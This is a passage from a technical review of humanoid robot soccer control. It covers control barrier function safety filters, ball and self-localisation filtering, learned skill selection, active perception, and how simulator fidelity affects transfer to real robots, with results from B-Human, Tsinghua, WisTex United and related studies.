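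minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a robot walks towards a stationary opponent and has to stay at least 0.5 m away. With d as the distance between them, h = d − 0.5 m, and ḣ is minus the closing speed. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes

closing speed ≤ 2h.

The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, 1 m/s at 1 m, and 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m. If the policy requests a steady 0.8 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 0.9 m away, then slows it gradually. In theory, the robot never gets as close as 0.5 m.

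This assumes that the robot can change speed as fast as the condition requires. A robot following the limit at 2 metres per second has to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop, and the opponent is only 1.5 metres away. The robot's speed met the condition at first, but a moment later no command it can carry out does. The filter's optimisation problem is then infeasible, and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can avoid this by including speed in h or by checking the whole braking manoeuvre in advance.

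### Position errors and moving opponents

The guarantee applies to the true distance, but the filter works from an estimate. If the estimate is 0.3 m too long, a robot 0.5 m from its opponent is treated as 0.8 m away, and the filter still allows it to approach at 0.6 m/s. The robot can keep approaching until it is almost 0.2 m away, and by then two humanoids would probably have collided.

Setting h = d − 0.8 m restores the guarantee for errors of up to 0.3 m. But when the estimate is correct, the robot has to stay at least 0.8 m from every opponent and can hardly compete for a ball at an opponent's feet.

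An opponent that moves uses up the margin as well, because the closing speed is the sum of both robots' speeds:

v_robot + v_opponent ≤ 2h.

At 0.8 m, an opponent that approaches at 0.6 m/s uses the entire allowance, so the robot has to stand still. At 0.6 m, the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s. If it cannot walk backwards that fast, the problem is infeasible again. A filter that treated the opponent as stationary would do worse, because a robot that started 1.5 m away and walked at the permitted speed would reach the 0.5 m limit after about 0.7 seconds, with the opponent still approaching.

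Two teammates can divide the allowance so that each approaches the other at no more than h per second. This works only if both robots follow the rule, and an opponent has no reason to follow it.

Some designers accept a weaker constraint so that the robot always has a command to execute. ARTEMIS's path controller adds a slack variable to the constraint that keeps the robot out of a zone around each obstacle. If another robot suddenly moves into its path, or a wrong estimate places ARTEMIS inside a zone, the controller can violate the constraint for a penalty and still find a solution. The method therefore cannot guarantee that the robot stays outside the zones, though in six trials around two virtual obstacles, it at worst touched their edges.

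### Experiments with several robots

Xu and colleagues compared filters for learned driving policies in simulation, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection. To make the test difficult, they used partly trained policies that drove fast and collided often. Without a filter, the policies caused 1.39 collisions per kilometre, even though the vehicles' acceleration and steering had limits.

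| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee failed | Full fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Barrier condition for the next step only, five versions | 0.25–1.22 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Barrier condition over a fixed braking period | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Shield that switches to braking | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Barrier condition until every vehicle has stopped | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

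Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step in which the problem was infeasible. Xu and colleagues' own filter, in the last row, checks whether all vehicles could still brake to a standstill without touching, so braking is always an available solution. The shield was equally safe but switched to full braking about 20 times as often. The extra braking made little difference in the experiment, where 1.18 vehicles per second reached their goals with the shield and 1.20 with their filter. Sudden braking would probably be worse for a walking robot, because it can also make the robot fall.

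The zeros depend on the assumption that all vehicles cooperate and that each broadcasts its state and route ten times a second without delay. Soccer robots cannot meet this assumption. Robots in RoboCup's Middle Division can send only a few messages a second and receive none from their opponents.

Filters do much worse around people or robots that do not cooperate. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, 2026) simulated a warehouse in which people ignored the robots. A filter written for known robot types broke its safety limits in 89–100% of episodes with new types. Wu attributes such failures to missing constraints, overestimated braking ability and conflicts between constraints. A soccer robot between two opponents could face such a conflict, since stepping away from one means stepping towards the other. It may also face opponents with body designs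 that its programmers have never tested it against.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield on robot-arm policies that work from images and written instructions. With moving hazards nearby, the shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% without significantly changing task success.

Engineers can also use a filter during training to prevent collisions, but the policy can come to depend on it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles while a filter corrected their actions. When the team removed the filter, robots trained with a standard learning algorithm collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had replaced many unsafe proposed actions with the same safe one, so the algorithm credited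 the unsafe actions with harmless results. The robots had also experienced almost no near-collisions during training.

Gadipudi and colleagues solved this by learning only from the corrected actions and by training the policy to copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states. With local sensing and no filter, the resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. In 17 of 18 flights with real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact, though a motion-capture system supplied the positions.

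Xu and colleagues used a simpler remedy, a penalty each time the filter changed an action. After this training, their driving policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre with the filter off, down from 0.89. Penalties don't always work as well. In Gadipudi and colleagues' hardest setting with local sensing, a method that combined an intervention penalty with a reward based on the barrier condition still led to collisions in 44% of episodes. A team that trains with a filter should therefore test the policy without it, because good results with the filter on may hide a policy that constantly proposes unsafe actions.

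### Dangers missing from the filter's input

A filter cannot prevent a danger that its input does not show. In a test by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter that used only a colour camera let the wax overheat in 85% of trials. When the filter also used an infrared camera, it prevented overheating in all 20 trials.

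In a hybrid, the policy and the filter often use the same state estimate. If that estimate is missing an opponent, the policy walks the robot forward and the filter does not override it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) found a similar problem in a learned system. The planner's compressed version of the camera image had lost an obstacle, so a filter using the same version could not react to the obstacle. A filter with its own representation, trained for safety, kept the obstacle and rejected about half as many safe actions.

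ARTEMIS has a partly independent check of this kind. Its learned detector found only 37% of the robots in a set of difficult test images. A separate module uses depth measurements to detect nearby objects without recognising what they are, and it missed no obstacles in three test runs. Those obstacles were stationary and the two tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both modules use the same stereo camera and would fail together if something covered it.

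A safety margin can absorb small errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that the barrier function h sometimes became slightly negative, where the guarantee does not apply, but an added margin around the obstacles still prevented collisions. The wheeled robot completed ten out of ten obstacle courses with the barrier filter, compared with seven out of ten for the best planner without one. If the filter made no difference, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three failures occurred without it.

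A fixed safety margin has to be large enough for the times when the model predicts poorly, so it is too cautious the rest of the time. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares its model's predictions with what the robot later observes, and becomes more cautious when recent predictions were poor. For a soccer robot, this could mean keeping a greater distance just after a collision or when the ball and field lines are hard to detect. But the filter can detect an error only from later observations, so an opponent that stays undetected would not make it more cautious.

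### Learned selectors

Reinforcement learning can also replace the hand-written rule that chooses between skills. Sutton and colleagues call the result a policy over options. It learns the value of starting option o in state s,

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)],

where k is the number of steps that the option lasts, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards in that time, and V(s′) is the value of the state in which it stops. A switch that makes the robot stumble reduces the later rewards, so a learned selector can discover for itself when switching is not worthwhile.

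It can learn this only if the simulator includes the stumble and the noisy estimates that cause unnecessary switches. In a simulator without legs or position errors, switching has no penalty. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than planned by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available, but their analysis assumes the agent knows the state. On a real robot with noisy estimates, the preferred option could change from one moment to the next, and interrupting options would bring back rapid switching.

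In table tennis, Dong and colleagues' learned selector beat hand-written rules in simulation. The designers had fixed when each choice was made, so the experiment tested only what to choose, not when to switch. In soccer, WisTex United, Tsinghua and B-Human all won their titles with hand-written selection, and none reports testing it against a learned selector.

Teams can also combine hand-written start conditions, which determine the skills available in each state, with a network that chooses among those skills. Code outside the network can enforce a minimum time before switching skills. Engineers could still rule out a skill between matches by editing its start condition. The network might sometimes choose a poor skill from those available, and a wrong state estimate could make a skill available when it should be ruled out.

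## Acting on uncertain perception

A wrong state estimate can activate the wrong skill, and it can also make the right skill miss. Many such errors start with the angle of the camera. According to B-Human's 2026 application to the league, its software calculates the torso's tilt from the motion sensor and the leg joints, then follows the joints up to the camera. It assumes that the ball is on the ground, so the distance is

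d = h / tan θ,

where h is the camera's height and θ is the angle of the ball below the horizontal. Suppose the camera is 1 m above the ground and the calculated tilt is wrong by one degree, so that the ball seems too far away. The error is about 4 cm for a ball at 1 m, 18 cm at 3 m and 50 cm at 5 m. It may also persist from one image to the next, in which case averaging several images does not remove it.

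Delay adds to the error. Tsinghua's robot can turn at 3 radians per second, and its ball positions are about 116 milliseconds old, so it can turn 20 degrees before it acts on one. Unless something corrects for that turn, a ball 1 m away appears about 35 cm to one side of its true position, and a kick aimed at the reported position misses.

A detector can, for example, report a ball that isn't there or miss one that is. B-Human's *Modeling* counts these false positives and false negatives as part of the noise that the state estimator has to handle.

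### Belief states and filters

The ideal response to noise is to update the belief state, the probabilities of all possible states of the world, at every step. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ is

b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over the previous states s. The sum is the prediction, which moves every possible state forward in time. Multiplying by Ω is the correction, which favours the states that make the new observation likely. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

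A Kalman filter simplifies this by storing only a best estimate and its uncertainty, in the form of a bell curve. Suppose it predicts that the ball is 2 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the camera then measures 2.6 m, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The filter moves its estimate towards the measurement by the fraction

K = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36.

The new estimate is 2.22 m, and its standard deviation falls to 0.24 m. When the camera misses the ball, the filter only predicts, and the uncertainty grows.

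Both halves of a soccer field look alike, so a robot's observations may fit two separate positions, which a single bell curve cannot represent. A particle filter keeps many guesses, called particles. It copies those that fit the observations and discards the rest.

B-Human combines the two methods to locate the robot. Its *Self-Localization* describes a particle filter with only 12 particles, each containing its own Kalman filter. Each particle matches the detected lines and crossings to a map of the field and ignores detections that fit badly. A particle is more likely to survive if it can match a larger share of the detections.

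Matching can also make an error grow. If a robot's position estimate is slightly off, the software may match a detected line to the wrong line on the map, which shifts the estimate further and makes the next match worse. B-Human attributes most of its localisation errors to this process. As a safeguard, the software calculates complete positions from distinctive combinations of field markings, such as the centre circle and the halfway line. If enough of these agree on a position far from the current estimate, it adds a particle there. Each combination fits two mirror-image positions, and the software chooses between them using the rules of the game and the robot's previous position.

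For 2023, B-Human removed another safeguard, which no robot had needed at RoboCup 2019. It compared a robot's ball sightings with those of its teammates and flipped the robot's estimated position if the comparison suggested that the robot had confused the two ends of the field. In the past, false ball sightings had caused it to flip the estimated positions of robots that were correctly localised. Hasselbring and colleagues estimate that the 2026 robots are typically less than about 10 cm from their calculated positions, but they base this on informal inspection of match videos and logs, not systematic measurement.

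The robot needs different filters for a stationary ball and a rolling one. B-Human (2019) describes running twelve Kalman filters at once, six of each kind, on the same measurements. In each frame, the software uses a filter that fits the latest measurement well and has a small uncertainty, and it restarts the worst filter in each group. Filters for a stationary ball can average out noise over a long period but lag behind when someone kicks the ball, while filters for a rolling ball follow the kick but can turn noise into apparent movement. Running both kinds gives a precise estimate of a ball at rest without a long delay when it moves, and the restarted filters can quickly find a ball that the referee has moved. The 2026 software still uses competing hypotheses of both kinds.

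Other code checks whether each detection is plausible before any of these filters receives it. Until 2016, false ball detections were so rare that B-Human used every detection. The league then introduced a black-and-white ball that resembles parts of the robots, so the team began to require several detections close together, which slightly delays the robot's reaction. The stricter checks also rejected many real rolling balls, which the detector recognises only weakly, so the team made an exception for weak detections that line up along a plausible path.

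### What a single best guess leaves out

A filter calculates how uncertain its estimate is, but a policy often receives only the estimate. Suppose a kick works if the ball is within 10 cm of its estimated position along one axis. The ball is that close about 95% of the time if the standard deviation is 5 cm, but only 26% of the time if it is 30 cm. Kicking makes sense in the first case, and looking again is probably better in the second. If the policy receives only the estimate, and it is the same in both cases, the policy has to choose the same action.

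A single guess can also put the ball somewhere it cannot be. If the ball is equally likely to have rolled to the left or right of an opponent, the average position is inside the opponent.

B-Human's localisation module outputs its uncertainty, but Labiosa and colleagues do not list it among the inputs to the WisTex United policies. The policies do receive the last three ball positions, which are a rough substitute because widely scattered positions suggest a poor estimate.

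### Memory inside the policy

A policy with memory can learn to do some of the filtering itself. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) on a NAO that learned to dribble a ball into a goal. The robot started from some demonstrations and practised on a real field, and its only position data came from its own sensors and Kalman filters.

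The team added a recurrent state-space model on top of these filters. This network carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Like a Kalman filter, it predicts at every step and corrects the prediction with a measurement only when the camera sees the ball, but it learns both operations from data. The policy receives the summary, its uncertainty and the size of the latest correction. In training, the network had to predict ball positions up to 40 steps ahead, or about 1.3 seconds. The team also hid the ball for 6 to 36 steps at a time and checked the network's predictions against the recorded positions.

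The robot scored its first goal after 10 minutes of practice. After 30 minutes, it succeeded in 100% of test attempts, compared with 0% for a policy without memory after the same amount of practice.

This result is better evidence about memory than about uncertainty, because the policy without memory also received rough measures of reliability, such as the time since the last sighting. But whenever the ball was out of view, the software replaced its position with a placeholder, so that policy had no estimate of where the ball was. It might have scored sometimes if it had kept receiving the Kalman filter's prediction. In simulation, Gao and colleagues' method also had a higher success rate than an ordinary recurrent memory, which suggests that separating prediction from correction helps as well. The policy ran on an external workstation, which RoboCup's rules would not allow in a match.

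*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a recurrent network that stores an estimate and its uncertainty in separate parts of its memory and passes both to the policy.

### Practice with faulty perception

A policy has little need to learn to use its memory when the simulator supplies exact positions. Xu and colleagues at UT Austin therefore trained their kicking policy in stages. A teacher policy first learned with exact positions. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher using noisy ball positions that arrived only about ten times a second and were missing when the ball was out of view. Finally, the student trained by reinforcement learning with the same imperfect ball positions.

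In simulation, the teacher scored in 81.1% of attempts. The student scored in 52.3% after imitation and 79.5% after its own practice. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score after imitation to situations that arise only with imperfect perception, which the teacher's example does not cover. When the team used standard PPO as the learning algorithm for the last stage, the student reached at most 64.8%.

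Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua based their simulated faults on measurements. A robot followed a ball for about an hour while a person moved it around the field, and a motion-capture system recorded the true positions. The team used the differences to build a virtual perception system with four properties:

- **Noise:** the error in the ball's position has a standard deviation of σ = 0.124d + 0.149 m, where d is the distance to the ball in metres.
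- **Delay:** a position arrives 116 milliseconds late on average, with a standard deviation of 18 milliseconds.
- **Update rate:** the system supplies about 25 positions a second.
- **Missed detections:** it detects 90% of balls in view up to 7 m away, and fewer beyond that.

The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.27 m at 1 m, 0.52 m at 3 m and 0.77 m at 5 m. Even at 1 m, the typical error is larger than the 23 cm arch of the foot, which the robot learned to kick with. The policy runs 50 times a second, so each position is about six policy steps old when it arrives.

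The policy has to get a better estimate of the ball's position than this from its 64-number summary of the last second. During training, a second network, the decoder, uses the summary to estimate values that only the simulator can supply, including the ball's true position and speed. Training adjusts both the decoder and the network that produces the summary to reduce the decoder's error, so the summary has to retain whatever helps to locate the ball.

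The virtual system leaves out false detections, which B-Human's software does a lot to reject. The ball's sudden moves in the simulator gave the policy some practice with jumps in the ball's position. But a policy that has learned to treat a jump as a real change in position may chase a false ball.

Ye and colleagues trained SkillX with similar noise and delays before using it with an onboard camera. When the ball leaves the view, their simulator keeps giving the policy the ball's last estimated position, whereas Tsinghua's sets the position to zero and switches off a detection flag. Ye's approach preserves the estimate, but without a flag or a memory, the policy cannot distinguish an old estimate from a current one.

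### Tsinghua's results in simulation and on the robot

All the tests with many trials took place in simulation. The physical tests checked the noise model and the localisation, but provided only qualitative evidence on occlusion (something blocking the view of the ball).

| Test | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Noise model | – | About 7,000 frames: error grew with distance as predicted, but was slightly smaller |
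| Ball error in the last second before a kick | 4,096 kicks: 0.344 m from the detector, 0.186 m from the decoder | – |
| Ball hidden for up to 0.3 s | 8,192 trials per duration: robot kicked the ball in over 90% and scored in over 50% | At about 0.3 s, robot kept going and kicked |
| Ball hidden for longer, up to 1.0 s | No kick in about 40%; the other kicks were much less accurate | At about 0.6 s, robot lost the ball and turned to search |
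| Error in the robot's position | – | Three runs of 120 s: grew by about 0.04 m/s without landmarks, stayed within about 1 m with them |

The decoder's estimate reduced the ball error by 46%. Averaging the roughly 23 detections in a one-second history would reduce the error by almost 80% if the measurements were independent and both the ball and the robot were stationary. But the robot is walking and turning, so each old measurement has to be converted to the robot's new position, which adds error, and the delay makes this harder.

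Wang and colleagues also trained a policy without the decoder, then trained a separate decoder to estimate the ball's position from the 64 numbers in the policy's memory. The estimates were no better than the raw detections, so reinforcement learning alone had not made the policy store a cleaner ball position in a form that a decoder could read. This test measured only the memory's content, and a policy with a noisier memory might still score fairly often.

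In the occlusion tests, the team blocked ball detections once the robot was within 1.4 m of the ball, about a second before the kick. The physical robot began to search after about 0.6 seconds, when its one-second history still contained earlier sightings, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the failure. The policy may have learned in training to search after a short gap in detections. If each detection fails independently 10% of the time, five failures in a row, or 0.2 seconds without a detection, occur about once in 100,000 sequences. A longer gap in training therefore nearly always meant that the ball had left the view. An opponent's leg can hide the ball for longer, but the policy has no input for opponents and cannot distinguish a hidden ball from one that has left the view. Gao and colleagues' method of hiding the ball for 0.2 to 1.2 seconds in training would expose the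 policy to such gaps.

The localisation module supplies the goal's position. A network estimates the robot's movement from joint and motion readings, and a particle filter corrects the estimate using goalposts, line crossings and penalty marks. The detector found at least one landmark in about 89% of 10,000 real camera frames, and more than five in 52%.

Without these corrections, an error growing at 0.04 metres per second reaches 1.3 m after about half a minute. That is half the width of the goal, so if the error is sideways, a robot aiming at the centre would hit the post. The corrections prevent this, but an error of up to 1 m still leaves little room for an inaccurate kick. (ARTEMIS's average of 17 cm looks much better, but it is an average over a different path and the Tsinghua figure is an upper limit.)

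### Moving to see better

A robot can also improve its perception by moving, which researchers call active perception. In simulation, the Tsinghua policy kept the ball in view most of the time, even without rewards for tracking it. Those rewards kept the ball closer to the centre of the image, which leaves more margin for sudden movements. When a ball rolled towards the edge of the view, the robot turned its head and torso to follow.

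If the robot loses the ball near the edge of the field, it turns towards the middle, walks there and then rotates. Wang and colleagues observed that during this search the decoder's ball estimates pointed to areas the robot had not yet searched, which they describe as spatial awareness of unexplored areas. But the policy's history covers only one second, so it has no record of where the robot looked five seconds ago. It could produce much of the same pattern from the robot's current position and turning direction.

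B-Human's 2019 software divides the field into half-metre squares, records when the robot last saw each one, and directs the head towards the square that has gone unseen for longest. Squares hidden behind other robots do not count as seen. If the ball was rolling when the robot lost sight of it, the squares along the ball's path come first.

ARTEMIS runs one behaviour tree for its neck alongside another for its body. Wang and colleagues at UCLA classify the ball as in view, remembered, predicted or lost. Depending on this state, the robot turns its neck to follow the ball, look where the ball should be going, or search for it. It can also look at landmarks when its own position becomes uncertain. Tsinghua's rewards for head movement, by contrast, concern only the ball.

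ARTEMIS remembers the ball's last position until the ball reappears, has been out of sight too long, or should be visible but isn't. To check the last condition, the software calculates which areas are hidden behind obstacles and keeps the remembered position if the ball could be in one of them. This lets it account for a ball hidden behind an obstacle, a case the Tsinghua policy cannot recognise. The method works only if the robot has detected the obstacle, and the UCLA team did not report how often it prevents a needless search.

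The clearest test of learned active perception is in *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), where a four-legged robot with an arm learned to return shots using only its onboard camera. A Kalman filter estimates the shuttlecock's flight, other code predicts where the robot can hit it, and a learned policy moves the legs and arm. The simulator included this filter and a model of camera errors based on real data. The policy earned more reward when the final position estimate was accurate.

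The robot learned to tilt its body upwards to keep the shuttlecock in view for longer, then tilt down to swing. In simulation, Ma and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on exact shuttlecock positions, which did not learn to track the shuttlecock and estimated its position less accurately. A third policy, directly rewarded for keeping the shuttlecock in view, also tracked it but used more mechanical power for its swings. Rewarding accurate position estimates thus worked better than rewarding keeping the shuttlecock in view, because it left the policy free to look away when looking was no longer useful.

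### Coupled and modular designs

The controller built by Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua depends on modules, although they contrast it with modular pipelines, which separate perception from control. A detector trained on about 30,000 labelled images finds the ball and the landmarks, other code projects them onto the ground, and the particle filter helps to locate the goal. The policy itself takes over only two tasks from the usual perception pipeline, filtering the ball's position and controlling the camera.

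The team left out a separate ball filter because it believed such filters adjust too slowly as the robot approaches the ball and cannot keep up with fast kicking movements. Its experiments do not test that claim. The 46% reduction in ball error is relative to raw detections, which a Kalman filter would also improve on. The faster kicks were measured against a hand-written strategy that used a different walk. A fairer test would train the same policy twice with the same simulated faults, once on raw detections and once on well-tuned filter output.

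The badminton robot shows that a policy can learn active perception even with a filter between it and the camera. Together with UT Austin's results, this suggests that the main benefit comes from training the policy with realistic perception errors, which engineers can do with either design.

ARTEMIS's designers also call their system tightly coupled, but they mean that its hand-built modules exchange information quickly. They acknowledge that heavy occlusion and clutter still limit its performance and consider hybrids a promising next step.

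The choice also affects maintenance. B-Human could reuse most of its filters on a new robot. If Tsinghua changed its camera and the errors no longer matched the virtual system, the team might have to measure the errors again and retrain the whole policy.

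## Training simulators and transfer to real robots

A policy's place in the stack determines what its training simulator must include. A policy that commands joints needs simulated legs, motors and ground contact. A policy that only requests walking speeds or kicks can train without them, because hand-built code on the real robot works out the steps and keeps the robot upright. Its simulator only has to reproduce the positions that the policy receives and how they change after each command. WisTex United trained all its 2024 policies this way except the near-goal policy.

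### AbstractSim and SimRobot

AbstractSim simulates almost no physics. At each time step, a simulated robot moves exactly as the policy specifies, without momentum or a gait. The rectangular robots cannot knock each other over. When one touches the ball, the ball moves in a predictable direction at a consistent speed, then slows at a fixed rate.

SimRobot is much older, and Laue, Spiess and Röfer (2006) were already comparing it with other physics simulators for RoboCup. It calculates the forces on every part of the robot, simulates the sensor readings and runs B-Human's real software on them. According to B-Human's *SimRobot* documentation, each active robot takes a lot of computation, as does rendering its camera images. To save time, some scenes skip perception and give the software correct detections, or even the true positions of the ball and robots, but they still simulate the physics.

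Labiosa and Hanna report that AbstractSim runs 30 times as fast as SimRobot. If simulation takes nearly all the training time, a three-week run in SimRobot would take about 17 hours in AbstractSim. Labiosa and colleagues also note that SimRobot cannot run many copies in parallel on a graphics processor.

The speed has a hidden cost, which Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, describe mathematically. A function φ turns the robot's full state, about 30 numbers for a NAO, into the few numbers that the abstract simulator keeps, such as (x, y, vₓ, v_y). A robot that is walking steadily and one that is about to stumble after a sharp turn can have the same four numbers, although the second should slow down. What happens next on the real robot therefore depends on its recent past as well as on its abstract state:

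P(next state | state, action) ≠ P(next state | state, action, earlier states and actions).

So abstraction creates partial observability even if every position is exact.

### The near-goal experiment

Labiosa and colleagues trained the near-goal policy separately in each simulator until it stopped improving, with the robot starting inside the goal box. They then tested both versions on real robots and in SimRobot. The attacker started with the ball and had a minute to score.

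| Opponents | Training simulator | Goals on real robots | Goals in SimRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | AbstractSim | 7/10 | 77/100 |
| Goalkeeper | SimRobot | 9/10 | 62/100 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | AbstractSim | 4/10 | 62/100 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | SimRobot | 9/10 | 60/100 |

On real robots, the version trained in SimRobot scored more often and more quickly. Its lead was clearest when there was a defender, although two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. In the goalkeeper-only test, the difference between 9 and 7 goals in ten attempts could be due to chance.

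A team that chose between the policies using SimRobot alone would probably have picked the wrong one. With only a goalkeeper, the policy trained in AbstractSim scored 15 percentage points more often than the one trained in SimRobot itself, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With a defender, the two scored about equally often.

The policy trained in SimRobot rose from about 60% in that simulator to 90% on the real robot, while the one trained in AbstractSim fell from 62% to 40% against a defender. SimRobot being harder than reality can't explain this by itself, because both policies would then have improved. The two had probably learned to touch the ball differently, and SimRobot probably models some kinds of contact better than others. Labiosa and colleagues say only that the AbstractSim version failed to generalise to the real world. They report one result per simulator, so luck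 in a particular training run may also have played a part.

SimRobot was thus good for training this policy but poor for testing it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, for reinforcement learning, a simulator's fidelity should be measured by how well the policies trained in it perform in the real world. By that standard, SimRobot was the better simulator for play near the goal, even though it predicted the scores badly.

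### Two robots trained only in AbstractSim

Labiosa and Hanna then used only AbstractSim to train pairs of NAOs to cooperate. Both robots used the same network, which output three walking speeds and could also request a kick or command the robot to stand. The robots failed to learn even simple individual play in the original simulator, so Labiosa and Hanna changed the simulator in three ways.

They first made movement more realistic by lowering the simulated walking and turning speeds to match the NAO's.

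Other changes deliberately made the simulator less realistic. The simulated robots were about four times the size of a NAO, and a kick happened instantly instead of taking about a second. The goal was half its real size, which also forced the robots to aim. Labiosa and Hanna had found that too much realism made the task so hard that the robots learned to play alone and never experienced the teamwork they were supposed to learn.

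Finally, they added random error to the ball's motion when the robot pushed it. They left kicks exact because B-Human's real kick is precise, unlike a real push.

Labiosa and Hanna tested the policies in six scenes, three on an empty field and three with a stationary defender, chosen so that cooperation would help. They then undid one change at a time and retrained. The table adds up the results from the three scenes of each kind, with 10 attempts per scene on real robots and 100 in SimRobot. They tried only four of the versions on real robots.

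| Training version | Robots, empty field | Robots, defender | SimRobot, empty field | SimRobot, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27/30 | 23/30 | 95% | 81% |
| Walking too fast | 20/30 | 17/30 | 78% | 44% |
| Walking too slow | – | – | 62% | 1% |
| Turning too fast | – | – | 82% | 51% |
| Realistic robot size | 10/30 | 21/30 | 76% | 40% |
| Realistic goal size | – | – | 91% | 29% |
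| Realistic kick delay | – | – | 54% | 60% |
| No random ball contact | 13/30 | 4/30 | 62% | 36% |
| Noise added to observations | – | – | 81% | 24% |

Randomizing ball contact in simulation mattered most for success on real robots. Without it, success fell from 50 of 60 attempts to 17. A push in AbstractSim always had the same result when contact was not randomized, so pushing was a dependable way to score and the policy hardly learned to kick. It kicked only once in all its trials on the real robots. With random error added, the policy learned that kicks are more reliable than pushes, without any model of the robot's feet. The effect varied a great deal between scenes. From one starting position on the empty field, the policy trained without random contact still scored nine times out of ten.

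When a simulated kick took as long as a real one, kicking was harder to learn, so the policy again came to rely on pushing.

The results for robot size are harder to explain. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that oversized robots learn to keep their distance from others, which fits the large drop in success in SimRobot when the true size was restored and a defender was present. On real robots, though, restoring the true size made almost no difference against a defender and led to 17 fewer goals out of 30 on the empty field. SimRobot predicted the full method's overall success rate well, at 88% compared with 83% on real robots, but it poorly predicted where restoring the true size would reduce scoring.

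Adding noise to the observed positions also made the policies worse. Labiosa and Hanna argue that B-Human's localisation is already accurate enough, so the noise only made it harder to learn where the ball was. The Tsinghua kick's training did include large perception errors, but that policy has to filter raw detections itself, while Labiosa and Hanna's policies receive estimates that B-Human's code has already filtered. Their evidence is also limited, because they tested observation noise only in SimRobot and do not say whether the policies received estimated or true positions there. If the positions were exact, the noise trained the policies to handle errors that were absent from the test.

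### Comparison with hand-written behaviour

Labiosa and Hanna also ran B-Human's hand-written behaviour in the same six scenes, again only in SimRobot. The times below are averages over successful attempts.

| Scene | Learned: success | B-Human: success | Learned: time to score | B-Human: time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field 1 | 88% | 87% | 36.5 s | 31.4 s |
| Empty field 2 | 100% | 100% | 16.4 s | 11.3 s |
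| Empty field 3 | 97% | 99% | 33.6 s | 21.3 s |
| Defender 1 | 84% | 69% | 34.1 s | 29.8 s |
| Defender 2 | 79% | 93% | 34.7 s | 14.2 s |
| Defender 3 | 80% | 98% | 33.2 s | 20.4 s |

The paper describes the two as performing on par, which is fair for success on the empty field. With a stationary defender, the learned policies did clearly better in one scene and clearly worse in two, and they were slower in all six, by 4 to 21 seconds. In a match, a moving opponent could use that extra time to reach the ball.

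Labiosa and Hanna warn that RoboCup matches are harder than these scenes, and they do not claim that the learned policies alone would match a competition team. Still, matching a champion's empty-field success rate is a good result for policies trained in a simple simulator of sliding rectangles. The policies also depended on the modules below them, and some attempts on real robots failed because the robot did not detect the defender.

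### When low fidelity is enough

The near-goal policy needed SimRobot, while the pairs' policies did not, because it depends more on the exact contact between foot and ball. It uses small sideways bumps that AbstractSim cannot represent. The pairs could walk to a good position and call B-Human's kick, whose result is easy to simulate. The type of command does not explain the difference, since all of these policies request walking speeds.

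A crude simulator is enough when hand-built code largely determines the result of each command and the simulator roughly reproduces that result, including how unpredictable it is. It is not enough when success depends on the policy controlling a detail that the simulator leaves out.

A lack of random ball contact in simulation may also help explain the near-goal result. Labiosa and colleagues do not mention this feature in their 2024 version of AbstractSim, and its absence greatly hurt performance in the later experiments. Adding it might have closed part of the gap, but neither study repeated the near-goal test with the improved simulator.

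Outside soccer, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found a case where policies trained with less simulated physics worked better on a real robot. The policies used a depth camera to guide four-legged robots through buildings. One simulator moved the robot directly to its next position, while others simulated its legs and their contact with the ground. On a Spot robot, the policies trained without leg physics reached the goal in all 15 runs, while those trained with it succeeded in 40% or 67% of runs, depending on the simulator.

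Truong and colleagues trained the policy without physics partly for speed. In a related comparison in simulation, policies trained this way got about ten times as much practice in less than half the time. Another reason was overfitting, since policies trained with physics did much worse when the team moved them to a different physics simulator. The policy did not have to control Spot's walking because the manufacturer's controller already did this well. Truong and colleagues agree that learning to walk, or to handle objects with a robot hand, still requires accurate physics.

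### Domain randomisation

When engineers cannot make a simulator accurate, they can vary it. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws settings ξ, such as masses, friction and delays, from a chosen range p(ξ), and training looks for the policy that does best on average:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

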